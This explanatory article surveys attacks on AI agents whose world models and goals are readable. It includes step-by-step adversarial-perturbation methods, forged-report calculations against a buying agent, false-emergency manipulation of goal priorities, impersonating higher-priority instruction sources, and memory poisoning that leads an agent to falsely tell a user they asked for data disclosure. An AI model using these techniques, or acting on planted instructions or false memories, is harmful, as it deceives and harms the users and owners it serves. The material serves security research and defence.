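# Security risks of exposing an AI agent's world model and goals

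## What an agent's world model and goals are, and how they become readable

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and observing the result. Examples include shopping assistants, game-playing programs and warehouse robots. An agent's world model is the part that predicts what the agent will observe and what its actions will cause. Its preferences, or goals, rank the possible outcomes, and the agent uses that ranking to choose between actions. Its belief state is what it currently takes to be true and how confident it is.

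In most AI systems, the world model and goals exist only as unlabeled numbers inside a neural network. When such a system does something odd, the people in charge can't look up whether it had its facts wrong or was pursuing the wrong goal. Some researchers therefore want agents whose beliefs and goals people can read. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, the IBM researcher Bo Wen (2025) proposed an agent that keeps both in plain language (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). Wen briefly mentions that a competitor or thief who obtains the text can read it too.

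*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers most designs. A world model turns the history of observations and actions into an internal state, then uses that state and a possible action to predict what will come next. The internal state is a summary and need not match the real state. Two histories can look identical for predicting reward but differ in the one fact that determines whether an action is safe.

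### The four parts of an active inference agent

Active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, represents an agent's world model and goals separately, which makes them easy to see. The agent uses probability to work out which hidden state of the world best explains its observations, and then which plan would lead to observations it prefers. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library that stores such an agent as four arrays of numbers, A, B, C and D.

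For example, a buying agent may need a machine part from a supplier it has never dealt with. The part is worth 100 to the agent if the supplier is reliable and 0 if not. The agent can read reports on the supplier before committing any money.

- A is the observation model, the probability of each observation in each hidden state. A reliable supplier gets a good report with probability 0.9, an unreliable one with probability 0.2.
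- B is the transition model, the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. Paying a reliable supplier brings a working part, paying an unreliable one brings junk, and nothing the buyer does will make the supplier more reliable.
- C holds the preferences: 100 for a working part, 0 for junk, less whatever the buyer pays.
- D holds the initial beliefs: a probability of 0.5 that the supplier is reliable.

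A and B together make up the world model. D is the initial belief state, which each observation updates. C represents the agent's goals. Active inference has no separate notion of reward, so Heins and colleagues write goals as a probability distribution over observations. For example, an agent that "wants" a body temperature of 37 degrees has a model that assigns a high probability to observing 37 degrees, and it acts to make that come true. Money values are a simplification, but they rank the outcomes the same way.

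The worst price at which a party would still agree to a deal is its reservation price. For this buyer (supposing it cares only about the average result and doesn't mind risk) that is 100 times the probability that the supplier is reliable, so 50 at the start. Now one good report comes in. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.818

and the reservation price goes up to 81.8. Odds give a quicker way to see it. A good report is 4.5 times as likely from a reliable supplier as from an unreliable one, so each good report multiplies the odds of reliability by 4.5. They start at 1 to 1, go to 4.5 to 1, and after a second good report stand at 20.25 to 1, which is a probability of 0.953 and a price of 95.3. A bad report divides the odds by 8, so a single bad one at the start would cut the price to 11.1.

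The price should rise to 95.3 only if the two reports are independent. If the second copies the first, it adds no information and the price should stay at 81.8. A buyer that can't tell a copy from new evidence will go up to 95.3 anyway.

None of this settles whether the buyer should buy now, walk away or ask for a report first. An active inference agent ranks plans like these by their expected free energy, a score where lower is better. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the score as a combination of pragmatic value, which is how well the predicted outcomes fit the agent's preferences, and information gain, which is how much the agent expects to learn. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, cut it up differently:

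expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the distance between the states a plan would probably lead to and the states the agent prefers. Ambiguity is how little the observations along the way would reveal about the hidden state. Novelty is how much the agent would learn about A and B by following the plan. The agent then converts the scores into probabilities, so it is more likely to choose plans with lower scores.

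Suppose the supplier charges 60. Buying at once loses 10 on average, and walking away gives 0. Requesting a report and buying only if it is good gives 12 on average, because the report is good with probability 0.55, and the buyer then pays 60 for something worth 81.8 on average. If the report is free, requesting it first is therefore the best choice on pragmatic value alone. An active inference agent would also value the information for its own sake, which is about 0.4 of the one bit needed to settle the question.

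Whoever sets an agent's preferences (C) has some influence over how good its model of the effects of actions (B) becomes. Torresan and colleagues gave four agents differently specified goals in a small grid world. Setting intermediate goals along the route produced the best performance, but it also led to less learning about those effects.

### Writing the four parts in plain language

Anyone with the file can inspect arrays like these, but they quickly become too large to read as the problem grows. With 1,000 states and ten actions, B needs ten million numbers. Wen would replace the arrays with sentences and have large language models reason over them. The buyer's A would then be something like "reliable suppliers get good reports nine times in ten, unreliable ones one time in five".

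Wen's examples come from visual puzzles. An agent might start with the belief "All transformations preserve object count" and, after persistent prediction errors, come to believe that some operations merge or split objects. The language model also ranks plans by reasoning in words about which would resolve more uncertainty and which better fits the preferences, whereas the pymdp library would calculate the ranking.

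The design has many such agents, arranged in levels. Higher agents send preferences to lower ones, each with a precision that expresses how confident the sender is in it. A preference works as a firm order when its precision is high and leaves room for new evidence when it is low. Lower agents report prediction errors back up. This gives the system a preference hierarchy, which determines which goals override others when they conflict. People write the first preferences and beliefs, including safety constraints that Wen places in the prompt and describes as immutable. But a prompt is ordinary text, so something outside the model would have to make it immutable.

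Wen criticizes current safety work for mostly trying to interpret a network after training or to engineer the right rewards. If beliefs and preferences are instead written in separate sentences, an overseer can read both, see which one led to a bad action, and correct that one. An agent that started gathering resources as a means to some other end would have to state that aim as an extension of its core preferences. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make a similar case for the numerical version: an observer can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did from its beliefs, preferences, predictions and candidate plans. They also argue that as agents explore more on their own, outside restrictions become less effective and control has to come through adjusting the preferences. In that case, an overseer needs to be able to change C as well as read it.

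Others besides Wen want to use ordinary language here. In the same month, the company Verses AI obtained a US patent, *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent* (Petersen, Heins and colleagues, 2025), which claims a way to specify such an agent in natural language.

Wen's paper discusses the security problem only in a short passage on malicious use. Attackers could use an exposed world model for adversarial attacks, which rely on inputs that make a model err in a way the attacker wants. They could also manipulate the preference hierarchy to cause unintended behaviour, or extract sensitive information from belief states. Wen proposes "access control and belief encryption mechanisms" as remedies but gives no design for either, and does not specify who may read what or explain how a language model would reason over encrypted beliefs. Wen ran no experiments on these attacks,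 and is open about the work being conceptual and its predictions hypothetical. The safety tests Wen plans would track whether agents accept correction, keep to their original constraints and reason in a humanlike way, but none of the tests involves an attacker.

All of this assumes that the readable beliefs are the ones driving the agent. Wen partly concedes that this assumption might fail. Wen objects to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, because a model may learn to produce safe-sounding text with no connection to its behaviour. A model that writes out its beliefs in English could do the same.

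Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured how far a model's actions depart from its beliefs. They ran gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, through 200 attempts at fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. They estimated its beliefs by asking it and by using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from the network's internal activity. They inferred its preferences from its choices. They then used the probe estimates and these preferences to compute how much expected value the model lost by not taking the best action under its own beliefs. The loss was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

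Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its beliefs, but sharper beliefs don't explain this, because the beliefs became harder to read. Probes for whether the agent held the key were right 100% of the time before reasoning and 89.5% afterwards. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. In another analysis, the model's preferred action changed 682 times during reasoning, but in only 14 of those cases any of its reported beliefs about the current state switched between right and wrong.

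The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model on one fixed grid, and a probe shows only that a fact can be recovered from the network, not that the network uses it. Still, the result suggests that an overseer or attacker who reads an agent's beliefs gets a useful but fallible forecast of its actions.

### Where current systems keep the four parts

Most commercial agents don't use active inference. They consist of a language model in a loop with some tools, and the four parts are still present but scattered.

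The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, hold most of A and B, including general knowledge of how suppliers behave and what follows from paying them. They also hold much of C, because training gives a model dispositions that no document lists. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a business puts before every conversation, states the explicit goals and starting beliefs. Memory files record what the agent has learned since. The tool list determines which actions B has to cover. The reasoning trace, the text that a model writes to itself before answering, is the closest thing to a belief state in use. Wen describes roughly the same layout: prompts change within a task, a searchable memory changes over the agent's lifetime, and retraining the weights is the slowest kind of learning.

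In agents with a learned world model, the parts are easier to tell apart, but nobody has put them into words. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human data. An encoder compresses each image into an internal state, which serves as the belief state. A sequence model and a dynamics predictor carry that state forward (B), and a decoder turns states back into images (A). A reward predictor and a critic, a network that estimates long-run reward, fill the role of C. D has no real counterpart beyond the internal state in which each run starts. The decoder lets people watch what Dreamer predicts. Given five images and the list of coming actions, Dreamer produced 45 frames of predicted video.

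*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which is built from three functions and has no decoder to turn its hidden state back into observations. The first function encodes past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a promising move and an estimate of who will win. Training optimizes only these predictions, so the hidden state has, in the paper's words, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Someone with every number in MuZero still couldn't simply look up how it represents the opposing king's position. Wang and colleagues add that models of this family may leave out safety-relevant facts. Neither an auditor nor a thief could recover those missing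 facts from the model.

Who can read all this depends on who built the agent and who runs it.

| Where it sits | What it holds | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's weights | A, B and the trained-in part of C | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them; hardly anyone can interpret them |
| System prompt | Stated goals (C), starting beliefs (D) | The business deploying the agent and the model's provider; usually not the users |
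| Memory | Beliefs acquired since | The deploying business, often the user as well |
| Reasoning trace | Current beliefs, comparison of plans | The provider; outsiders often get only a summary or an encrypted copy |
| Tool list | The actions B has to cover | The deploying business and the provider |
| Dreamer's internal state | Belief state | Whoever runs it, partly as video |
| MuZero's hidden state | Belief state | Whoever runs it, as unlabelled numbers |

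### Reading, changing and asking

Reading an agent's internals and changing them are separate powers, and a person can have either without the other. A supplier with read access to the buyer's beliefs after one good report learns that the buyer would pay 81.8. A supplier with write access could set D to 0.9 at the outset, making the reservation price 90 before any report arrives. An auditor can typically read a log but not alter it, whereas a stranger who slips a note into an agent's memory may never see what else is there. Anyone who can send the buyer a report can also move its beliefs without access to its internals, because A is designed to respond to reports.

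NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker controls in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works through the normal interface, often by sending queries and looking at the answers. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST points out that seeing material may be crucial even to an attacker who can't modify it, because the stronger white-box attacks depend on seeing it.

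These labels fit plain-language agents poorly. A supplier who has read the buyer's prompt and memory but has never seen its weights is only a gray-box attacker, yet already knows the buyer's reservation price, the most it will pay. An attacker with MuZero's weights, code and training data has white-box access but can't read any of its beliefs in words, though they can run a private copy on any position and see how it responds. Even with only black-box access, a supplier can find a fixed reservation price between 0 and 100 to within one unit by making seven yes-or-no offers, provided the buyer answers truthfully and the supplier can keep asking.

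Reading a language-model agent's reasoning and changing it are unusually closely linked, because the reasoning trace is text that the model then acts on. Okcu and colleagues changed first the text and then the network's activity. To change the text, they added one sentence to the model's unfinished reasoning, asserting that its second-choice action was the correct one. When the model had so far assigned a probability below 0.7 to the action it would otherwise have taken, it switched to the suggested action in every case. When that probability was 0.95 or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

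Okcu and colleagues then edited the network's activations (its internal activity) directly, at a point where they could read how decided the model was. Pushing the activations towards a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Completely replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning worked in 20.8%. They caution that other edits might succeed where these failed. Still, these results suggest that an intruder who can insert a line into the reasoning trace has more control over the agent than one who can edit its activations, and needs much less skill.

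## Using a known world model to choose misleading inputs

Suppose an unreliable supplier offers the buying agent a junk part for 70. Without any reports, the buyer would pay at most 50, so it won't buy. But the supplier has read the buyer's observation model and knows that each good report multiplies the odds of reliability by 4.5, so it can calculate in advance how many reports to forge. One forged good report will raise the buyer's reservation price to 81.8, and the buyer will then pay 70 for the junk part. At a price of 90, the supplier needs two forgeries, which raise the reservation price to 95.3.

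For any price p, the supplier needs the smallest number of forged reports n for which

4.5ⁿ > p / (100 − p)

The right-hand side is 2.33 at a price of 70, 9 at 90 and 24 at 96. At 96, the supplier would need three forgeries. If the buyer already holds one genuine bad report, the right-hand side becomes 8 times larger, so the supplier needs two forgeries at 70 and three at 90. The calculation holds only if the buyer treats the forgeries as genuine, independent reports.

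The supplier can also predict that the buyer will ask for a report, which the supplier intends to forge. At a price of 70, requesting a free report and buying only if it is good is worth 0.55 × (81.8 − 70), or about 6.5 on average, which is better than walking away.

### Calculating the input when the agent sees images

An agent that sees through a camera has no short list of reports to forge. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking which of them to change. An attacker who has the model can calculate it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, a set of robustness tests for world models, give the general form:

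δ* = arg max L(o + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here o is the image the agent would have seen and δ is the change to it. L is a score for how far the altered image moves the agent in the direction the attacker wants. The bound ε keeps the change small enough to escape notice. For the forger, L would be the buyer's belief that the supplier is reliable, and the bound would be the number of reports the forger can get away with. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

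1. Choose what to change in the agent: its belief state, its prediction of the future or its ranking of plans. Write that down as L.
2. Run the image through the model and calculate the gradient of L, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase L.
3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases L.
4. Pull back any value that has moved by more than ε, then repeat from step 2.

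The fast gradient sign method takes one step of the full size ε. Projected gradient descent repeats small steps and usually finds stronger attacks. Read access matters at step 2 because the attacker calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network's weights. Reading the model doesn't give the attacker a way to get the altered image in front of the agent.

### Choosing what the agent believes

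*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) attacks LeWorldModel, a world model with public weights. In one of its tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a position shown in a goal image. An encoder turns the camera image and the goal image into 192 numbers each. The planner then predicts where various sequences of actions would lead and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal's numbers.

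The attackers drew a copy of the scene with the block moved by 17 pixels and ran it through the public encoder. They then searched for a small change to the real image that would make the encoder produce almost the same 192 numbers. Their main experiments changed no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 255, and each image took about half a second. The attackers needed the encoder but not the predictor or the planner.

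They used a probe that was not part of the attack to check what the encoder now represented. The probe placed the block nearer to the false position than to the true one in 73% of scenes, and in 98% when they doubled the bound to 8.

Altering only the goal image cut the planner's success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%, while random noise with a bound of 8 left it at 87.7%. When Bhosikar and colleagues gave the planner a picture of the wrong goal, it succeeded in 18.3% of episodes, so the invisible change caused most of the drop in success that replacing the goal did. The attack also steered the agent. With the bound at 8, the block ended nearer to the attackers' position than to the real goal in 65% of episodes.

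LeWorldModel has a built-in check that measures how far each new observation differs from the model's prediction. The check flagged every isolated altered frame, but only about half of the sequences in which the attackers altered all the frames consistently. It can't detect an altered goal image, because the model never predicts the goal.

A false belief does harm only when a decision depends on it. In another task, moving a cube, the attack fooled the encoder just as well but reduced success only from 70.0% to 53.2%. In 73.2% of those episodes, the cube started close enough to its goal. Similarly, the supplier would gain nothing by forging good reports for a part priced at 20, since the buyer would buy it anyway.

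### Attacking values, predictions and plans

Belief is one of several targets, and it may not be the best one. Zhang and colleagues attacked four agents of the Dreamer type on 20 simulated robot and control tasks. The attacker had every parameter, gradient and internal state. They tried five versions of L:

- make the agent's choice of action differ from its normal choice
- make the agent undecided between actions
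- lower the critic's estimate of future reward
- push the belief state away from where it would have been
- make the state inferred from the image conflict with the state the model predicted

Each agent's score, which has a maximum of 1, is its average performance over a range of bounds. Under random noise, the standard Dreamer agent scored 0.92 on the robot-arm tasks and 0.80 on the control tasks. The attack on the model's predictions lowered these scores to 0.55 and 0.40.

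Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the critic's estimate did the most damage in 32, and making the agent undecided did the most in 28. Attacking the agent's belief state or its predictions did the most damage in only 4 each. These counts don't show how large the margins were, but they suggest that an attacker who can read everything will often do more damage by targeting how the agent rates its situation than by targeting what it believes the situation to be.

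Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, aimed at the ranking of plans. An agent that plans with a world model imagines many possible futures, scores them, and acts on the best. Lowering every score by the same amount would leave the ranking, and so the action, unchanged. Their attack therefore finds the steps with the highest scores in each imagined future and looks for a small patch, placed over part of the image, that lowers those in particular. For each such step it calculates

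ΔJ = score with the patch − score without it

and adjusts the patch to make ΔJ negative. Extra terms discourage the patch from raising any score, or from lowering scores further than necessary. The attacker needs the model and a few recorded episodes to practise on. One fixed patch then serves for the whole task.

Duan and colleagues compared their patch with a random one on DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer that collected diamonds in *Minecraft*, and TD-MPC2, which searches for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. The patch had a size ratio of 0.09 and a perturbation budget of 64. If the budget uses the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the patch would be plainly visible, unlike the changes to LeWorldModel's images.

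| Agent and task | Loss of score, random patch | Loss of score, TRAP patch |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Crafter (a survival game) | −0.1% | 63.2% |
| DreamerV3, humanoid walking | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| DreamerV3, dog running | −0.3% | 9.8% |
| TD-MPC2, cheetah running | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| DreamerV3, Breakout (Atari) | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| DreamerV3, Seaquest (Atari) | 97.2% | 97.5% |

Knowing the model adds almost nothing on the Atari games, because almost any patch ruins the agent's performance. It adds a lot on the other tasks, though the amount varies. Duan and colleagues report success rates of 100% for many tasks, but they count an episode as a success whenever the score falls at all. By that measure, a random patch succeeds about half the time on several tasks where it does no harm on average. The losses in the table are better evidence, as is a further test in which the attack almost stopped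 working when they removed the part of the calculation that targets the top scores.

TRAP is called a backdoor, which is confusing because it doesn't change the model's parameters or training data. Planting a backdoor normally requires write access, because the attacker tampers with the model or its training beforehand so that it misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. TrojanWorld is a backdoor in this usual sense, and Wang and colleagues list it among attacks on the stage where a model updates from feedback. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) likewise lists insiders who poison training data or alter saved models separately from attackers who calculate misleading inputs. Hiding a model's contents doesn't protect against someone who has already changed them.

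### How long the deception lasts

A world model carries its belief state forward, so one false image can affect later decisions. On four of the control tasks, Zhang and colleagues limited when the attacker could act. Dreamer's score fell to 0.59 when the attack on predictions altered every frame, to 0.75 when it altered only the first half of the episode, and to 0.80 when it altered only the second half. The larger drop from early changes fits the idea that early errors stay in the agent's memory.

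The agent also recovered when it got enough clean images. Altering every second frame gave a score of 0.80, but altering every fourth gave 0.95, almost the same as with random noise. An attacker who controls the camera only occasionally therefore gains little, even if they know the model well.

Parmar's small experiments suggest that a world model's design also affects how much an attack is amplified. The amplification ratio for an attack was 2.26 in a simple recurrent world model and 0.65 in a version with randomness built in.

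### How much the attacker gains from seeing inside

Random noise is a weak baseline for these attacks because it represents an attacker who isn't trying. A real outsider can send an input, watch what the agent does and adjust the next one, so the useful comparison is between determined attackers with and without access to the world model. Bhosikar and colleagues leave determined attackers without access for future work, and Duan and colleagues don't test them either.

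*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a program that searches for the most damaging combination of attack method, bound, number of steps and other settings. The program first tries settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour, then uses the results to choose the next ones. The bounds mostly ranged from 2 to 20 on the 255 scale.

DreamerV3's loss is given as a share of its normal score, so 1 means it lost roughly all of that score and a higher number means its score went negative. On 26 Atari games the average loss was 1.03, against 0.45 with randomly chosen settings. One game, PrivateEye, inflates the first average with a loss of 7.15. Without that game, the averages are about 0.79 and 0.41. On 20 control tasks, the average loss was 0.68, against 0.35 with random settings.

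Those figures compare ways of searching, and in most of them the attacker had access to the model's internals. But Guo and colleagues also report the best result for each of five attack methods on each of 20 control tasks. One of the five, Square Attack, is a black-box method that changes square regions of the image by trial and error. Averaged over the tasks, it lowered the agent's score by 0.09, while the four methods that use the model's internals lowered it by between 0.43 and 0.65.

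This is the most direct measure of what access adds to an attack on a world model's images, but it probably overstates the difference. Part of the gap arises because the search allowed Square Attack at most 160 steps, which is few for trial and error. The search also capped Square Attack's bound at 16, compared with 20 for the other methods, and penalized slow attacks. Even under these limits, Square Attack cut the score by 73% on one task, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object, and beat three of the four informed methods.

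Before these world models existed, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) examined how much an attacker gains from having a game-playing agent's network. The cleanest comparison is in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022), where the attackers learned to beat the target by playing simulated football against it, without altering any images.

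Casper and colleagues trained four kinds of attacker against each of 20 targets. The first saw only the game. The second also saw, at every moment, how likely the target was to choose each action and the target's estimate of how well it was doing. The third saw the activity in the last layer of the target's network, and the fourth saw all of this information. The two that saw the network's activity played as well after 5 million training steps as the first did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger.

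The second attacker also beat the blind one. It could see only the target's intentions and the target's own assessment of its position, not gradients or the network's inner layers. A readable agent would expose much the same information. But the attacker had to see this information while the target was choosing its move. A stolen log from last week wouldn't provide that, though a stolen copy of the model might.

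Casper and colleagues think this favours the defender, since developers normally have such access to their own models and attackers don't. That advantage shrinks if the agent's internals leak. (They also attacked a language model, GPT-2, but there the attacker could change the network's activity as well as see it, so the result says little about reading alone.)

An outsider without access to the target model can also compute misleading inputs on a similar one. In one control task, Zhang and colleagues calculated altered images on one agent and showed them to the other three. The loss of performance on their scale averaged 0.76 to 0.77 with one agent as the stand-in and 0.55 to 0.56 with another. They don't report the results of attacking each stand-in itself, so readers can't tell how much larger the loss would have been with access to the real target. The four agents also had the same size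 and training procedure, which made them better stand-ins than most outsiders could find. Even so, hiding a model's weights protects it less if a closely related model is public or if the attacker can rebuild it from its behaviour.

Attackers also benefit from access to the agent's defences. Zhang and colleagues tried cleaning the images before passing them to the agent, for example with JPEG compression. This recovered part of the lost performance, but much less once the attacker accounted for the cleaning when calculating the gradient.

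### Misleading a model without reading it

An attacker can exploit some general weaknesses without knowing anything about the particular model. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studied text world models, which predict what a computer will display after a command. A software agent can consult one before it runs a command. If the model predicts a harmless result, the agent runs the command, so the attacker wants a script that does something other than what the model predicts.

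Imgrund and colleagues had a free language model write 700 short scripts in seven categories. They ran each script on an isolated test system and compared the result with the predictions of two public models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. They didn't use the weights of either model to design the scripts. Three causes of failure would affect almost any model of this kind:

- **Computability.** No method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish, and for some programs the only way to find out how long they take is to run them. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right answer to one calculation within a 30-second limit, possibly because it remembered the answer from training. The real calculation hadn't finished after an hour. A model that makes this mistake can approve a script that ties up the whole machine.
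- **Non-determinism.** When several processes compete, the order in which they finish can change from one run to the next. The model predicts one order. An attacker can write a script that does harm only in another.
- **Missing knowledge.** The model doesn't know exactly what is installed on the real machine. Both models predicted that a command with a recently added option would work. They knew about the option, but the test system had an older version of the tool, and the command failed.

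Qwen-AgentWorld got the exact output wrong in 52% of the scripts in the first category, 69% in the second and 59% in the third. Code World Model was wrong in 69%, 91% and 91%. The highest failure rate, 95% for Qwen-AgentWorld, came from a fourth category, in which the output depends on something outside the script, such as which network connections exist. (In a separate test, both models also underestimated running times in 95% of cases.)

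Exact match is a strict standard, since a script that prints three letters in a different order than predicted has usually done no harm. Qwen-AgentWorld was right 91% of the time about whether scripts would report success or an error. Imgrund and colleagues measured wrong predictions, and an attacker would still have to turn one into a successful attack. But the attacker can test scripts without time pressure and needs only one that works.

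Secrecy offers little protection here. Keeping Qwen-AgentWorld's weights private wouldn't help it predict the outcome of a race between processes. Reading the description of the machine given to the model could help an attacker choose a detail that the model has wrong, and the description may also contain secrets. But the attacker doesn't need that description for most of these scripts.

The second attack feeds an agent false measurements. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an active inference agent that tracks electricity demand on the German grid. They assumed an attacker who could change the meter readings, perhaps through a compromised sensor, but had no access to the agent's model. They shifted every reading by 600 MW for ten hourly steps.

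The agent's belief about demand moved by up to 490 MW, rather than the full 600, because the agent weighs each reading against what it already expected. After the false readings stopped, the belief recovered within three steps. Language models explaining the agent's actions in plain English flagged nothing unusual in any of their 30 explanations.

Raval and colleagues chose a shift of 600 MW, about one and a half times the agent's average error of 403 MW in normal operation, as the size a careful attacker would pick. A shift well below the average error would be lost in it and achieve little, while one far above it would set off any simple alarm. The researchers didn't test whether such an alarm would have missed the 600 MW shift. The false belief did no real damage, since the agent could adjust generation by at most 5 MW at a time on a grid of about 50,000 MW.

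The attack needed no access, but choosing its size required some knowledge of the agent. Raval and colleagues knew the 403 MW figure because they had built the system. An outsider would have to estimate it, find it in a published evaluation or guess. Someone who could read both the agent's beliefs and the true demand could calculate it.

### When reading the model is worth the trouble

A supplier who can't read the buyer's model could forge one report, see whether the buyer accepts, and forge another if it doesn't. If forgeries are free and nobody checks them, this supplier ends up making the same one or two forgeries as a supplier who has read the model. Knowing the model becomes valuable when attempts are expensive or risky. Suppose all reports must be submitted together and each forgery has an independent 20% chance of exposure. A supplier who has read the model and is asking 70 sends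 one forgery and escapes exposure 80% of the time. A supplier who hasn't read it might send three to be safe, which lowers the chance of escaping exposure to 51%. Keeping the model secret is therefore more useful when the buyer limits how often outsiders can try and checks what they send.

An attacker who can read the model still needs a way to reach the agent's inputs. Even if the model is hidden, the buyer would need some way to check where reports come from to stop forgery.

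None of these experiments attacked an agent like the one Wen proposes, whose world model is written in sentences. The results for gradient attacks don't carry over directly, because a written world model contains no weights from which to calculate a gradient. If leaked, it would reveal which evidence the agent trusts, how much each piece will shift its beliefs, and how much more it needs before it acts, which is closer to what the supplier learned about the buyer. Casper and colleagues' football experiments suggest that this kind of knowledge can help an attacker considerably, but nobody has yet measured how much it helps against an agent that reasons in plain language.

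## Using a known order of goals to redirect an agent

A supplier can use a forged report to change what the buying agent believes, but it has to choose which false belief to plant. If the supplier has read the agent's goals and knows which one takes priority when two conflict, it can pick the belief that will change the agent's behaviour most, without altering the goals.

### How agents settle conflicts between goals

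In Wen's design, each preference reaches a lower agent with a stated confidence, so anyone who can read that confidence knows which preferences are flexible. Two other features would help an attacker. Agents attend first to the observations they predicted worst, so they consider a surprising report before others. An agent that needs help may also publish its task requirements to recruit other agents, which reveals its goals to all of them.

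In language-model agents, an instruction's priority depends on its source. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) defines an instruction hierarchy as a requirement to follow lower-priority instructions only when they don't conflict with higher-priority ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, ranks root-level rules first, followed by system messages, instructions from the application's developer, instructions from the user, and default guidelines.

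Text from tools, files and web pages has the lowest priority. By default, the model should treat any instruction in it as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, specifically praises this rule. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, when instructions have equal rank, explicit ones override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones.

A supplier that knows this order can tell whom to impersonate, since the agent will follow text that passes for the developer's over anything the user asked for. If the supplier can only add text at the user's level, its best option is to state its request outright and put it last. The supplier can also use the order to work out which rules allow exceptions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override the hard rules. Context can change the defaults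 on tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can change those on truthfulness and objectivity.

### A false claim about the top goal

Suppose the buying agent has three goals, in strict order:

1. Prevent injuries to the owner's staff.
2. Buy only from suppliers on the owner's approved list.
3. Pay as little as possible.

A worn part in one of the owner's machines needs replacing. An approved supplier offers a new one for 60, arriving on Friday, and an unlisted supplier offers one for 140, arriving tonight. As far as the agent knows, the worn part is harmless until Friday, so both offers meet the first goal equally well. The approved supplier's offer better meets the second goal, so the agent accepts it and pays 60.

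Now the unlisted supplier, who has read the goals, publishes a false notice that worn parts of this type have shattered and injured people. The agent doubts it and puts the chance of an injury before Friday at only 2%. But delivery tonight would reduce that chance to zero, so the offers no longer tie. Under a strict order, the agent chooses by the first goal alone and pays 140 to a supplier its owner never approved. An overseer who checks afterwards will find that all three goals are intact and that the agent followed them.

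Weights make this harder than a strict order does. Suppose the owner counts an injury as a loss of 10,000 and a purchase off the approved list as a loss of 1,000. Buying tonight then costs an extra 1,080, including the 80 difference in price, and the agent will do it only if

p × 10,000 > 1,080

where p is the probability of an injury before Friday. The supplier has to get p above 10.8%, so the 2% from a single notice is far too little. If each forged accident report multiplies the odds by 4.5, as the good reports did for the buyer earlier, one more report raises p to 8.4% and a second raises it to 29%. A supplier who has read the weights and the observation model knows to forge two. One who knows only that safety comes first has to guess.

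The attack also depends on the agent overlooking a better option. Switching the machine off until Friday would prevent the injury, follow the approved list and cost only 60 for the part. The supplier therefore has to make its own offer look like the only way to achieve the top goal.

The risk also depends on whether the top goal tells the agent to achieve something or only forbids something. If the first goal were "never install a part believed to be dangerous", a false notice about the approved supplier's part could stop that purchase, but it wouldn't send the agent to an unlisted supplier. OpenAI describes its hard rules as mostly prohibitive, and it doesn't want its models to autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity. With rules like these, an attacker can more easily cause a refusal than a particular action.

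Besides staging a false emergency, the supplier could redirect the agent by changing its stored goals or by posing as someone entitled to give it orders.

### Changing the stored goals

With write access to the agent's files, the supplier could add itself to the approved list. Read access would help a little by showing where the list is and what an entry looks like.

Few outsiders have such access. But many agents write to their own memory, and some of what they write comes from strangers. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, describe how a planted document can become a false preference:

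1. The agent reads an untrusted document asserting that the user prefers public disclosure of data.
2. When the agent later condenses its notes, the language model turns this assertion into an entry in the user's profile.
3. In another session the agent retrieves the entry without its source and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

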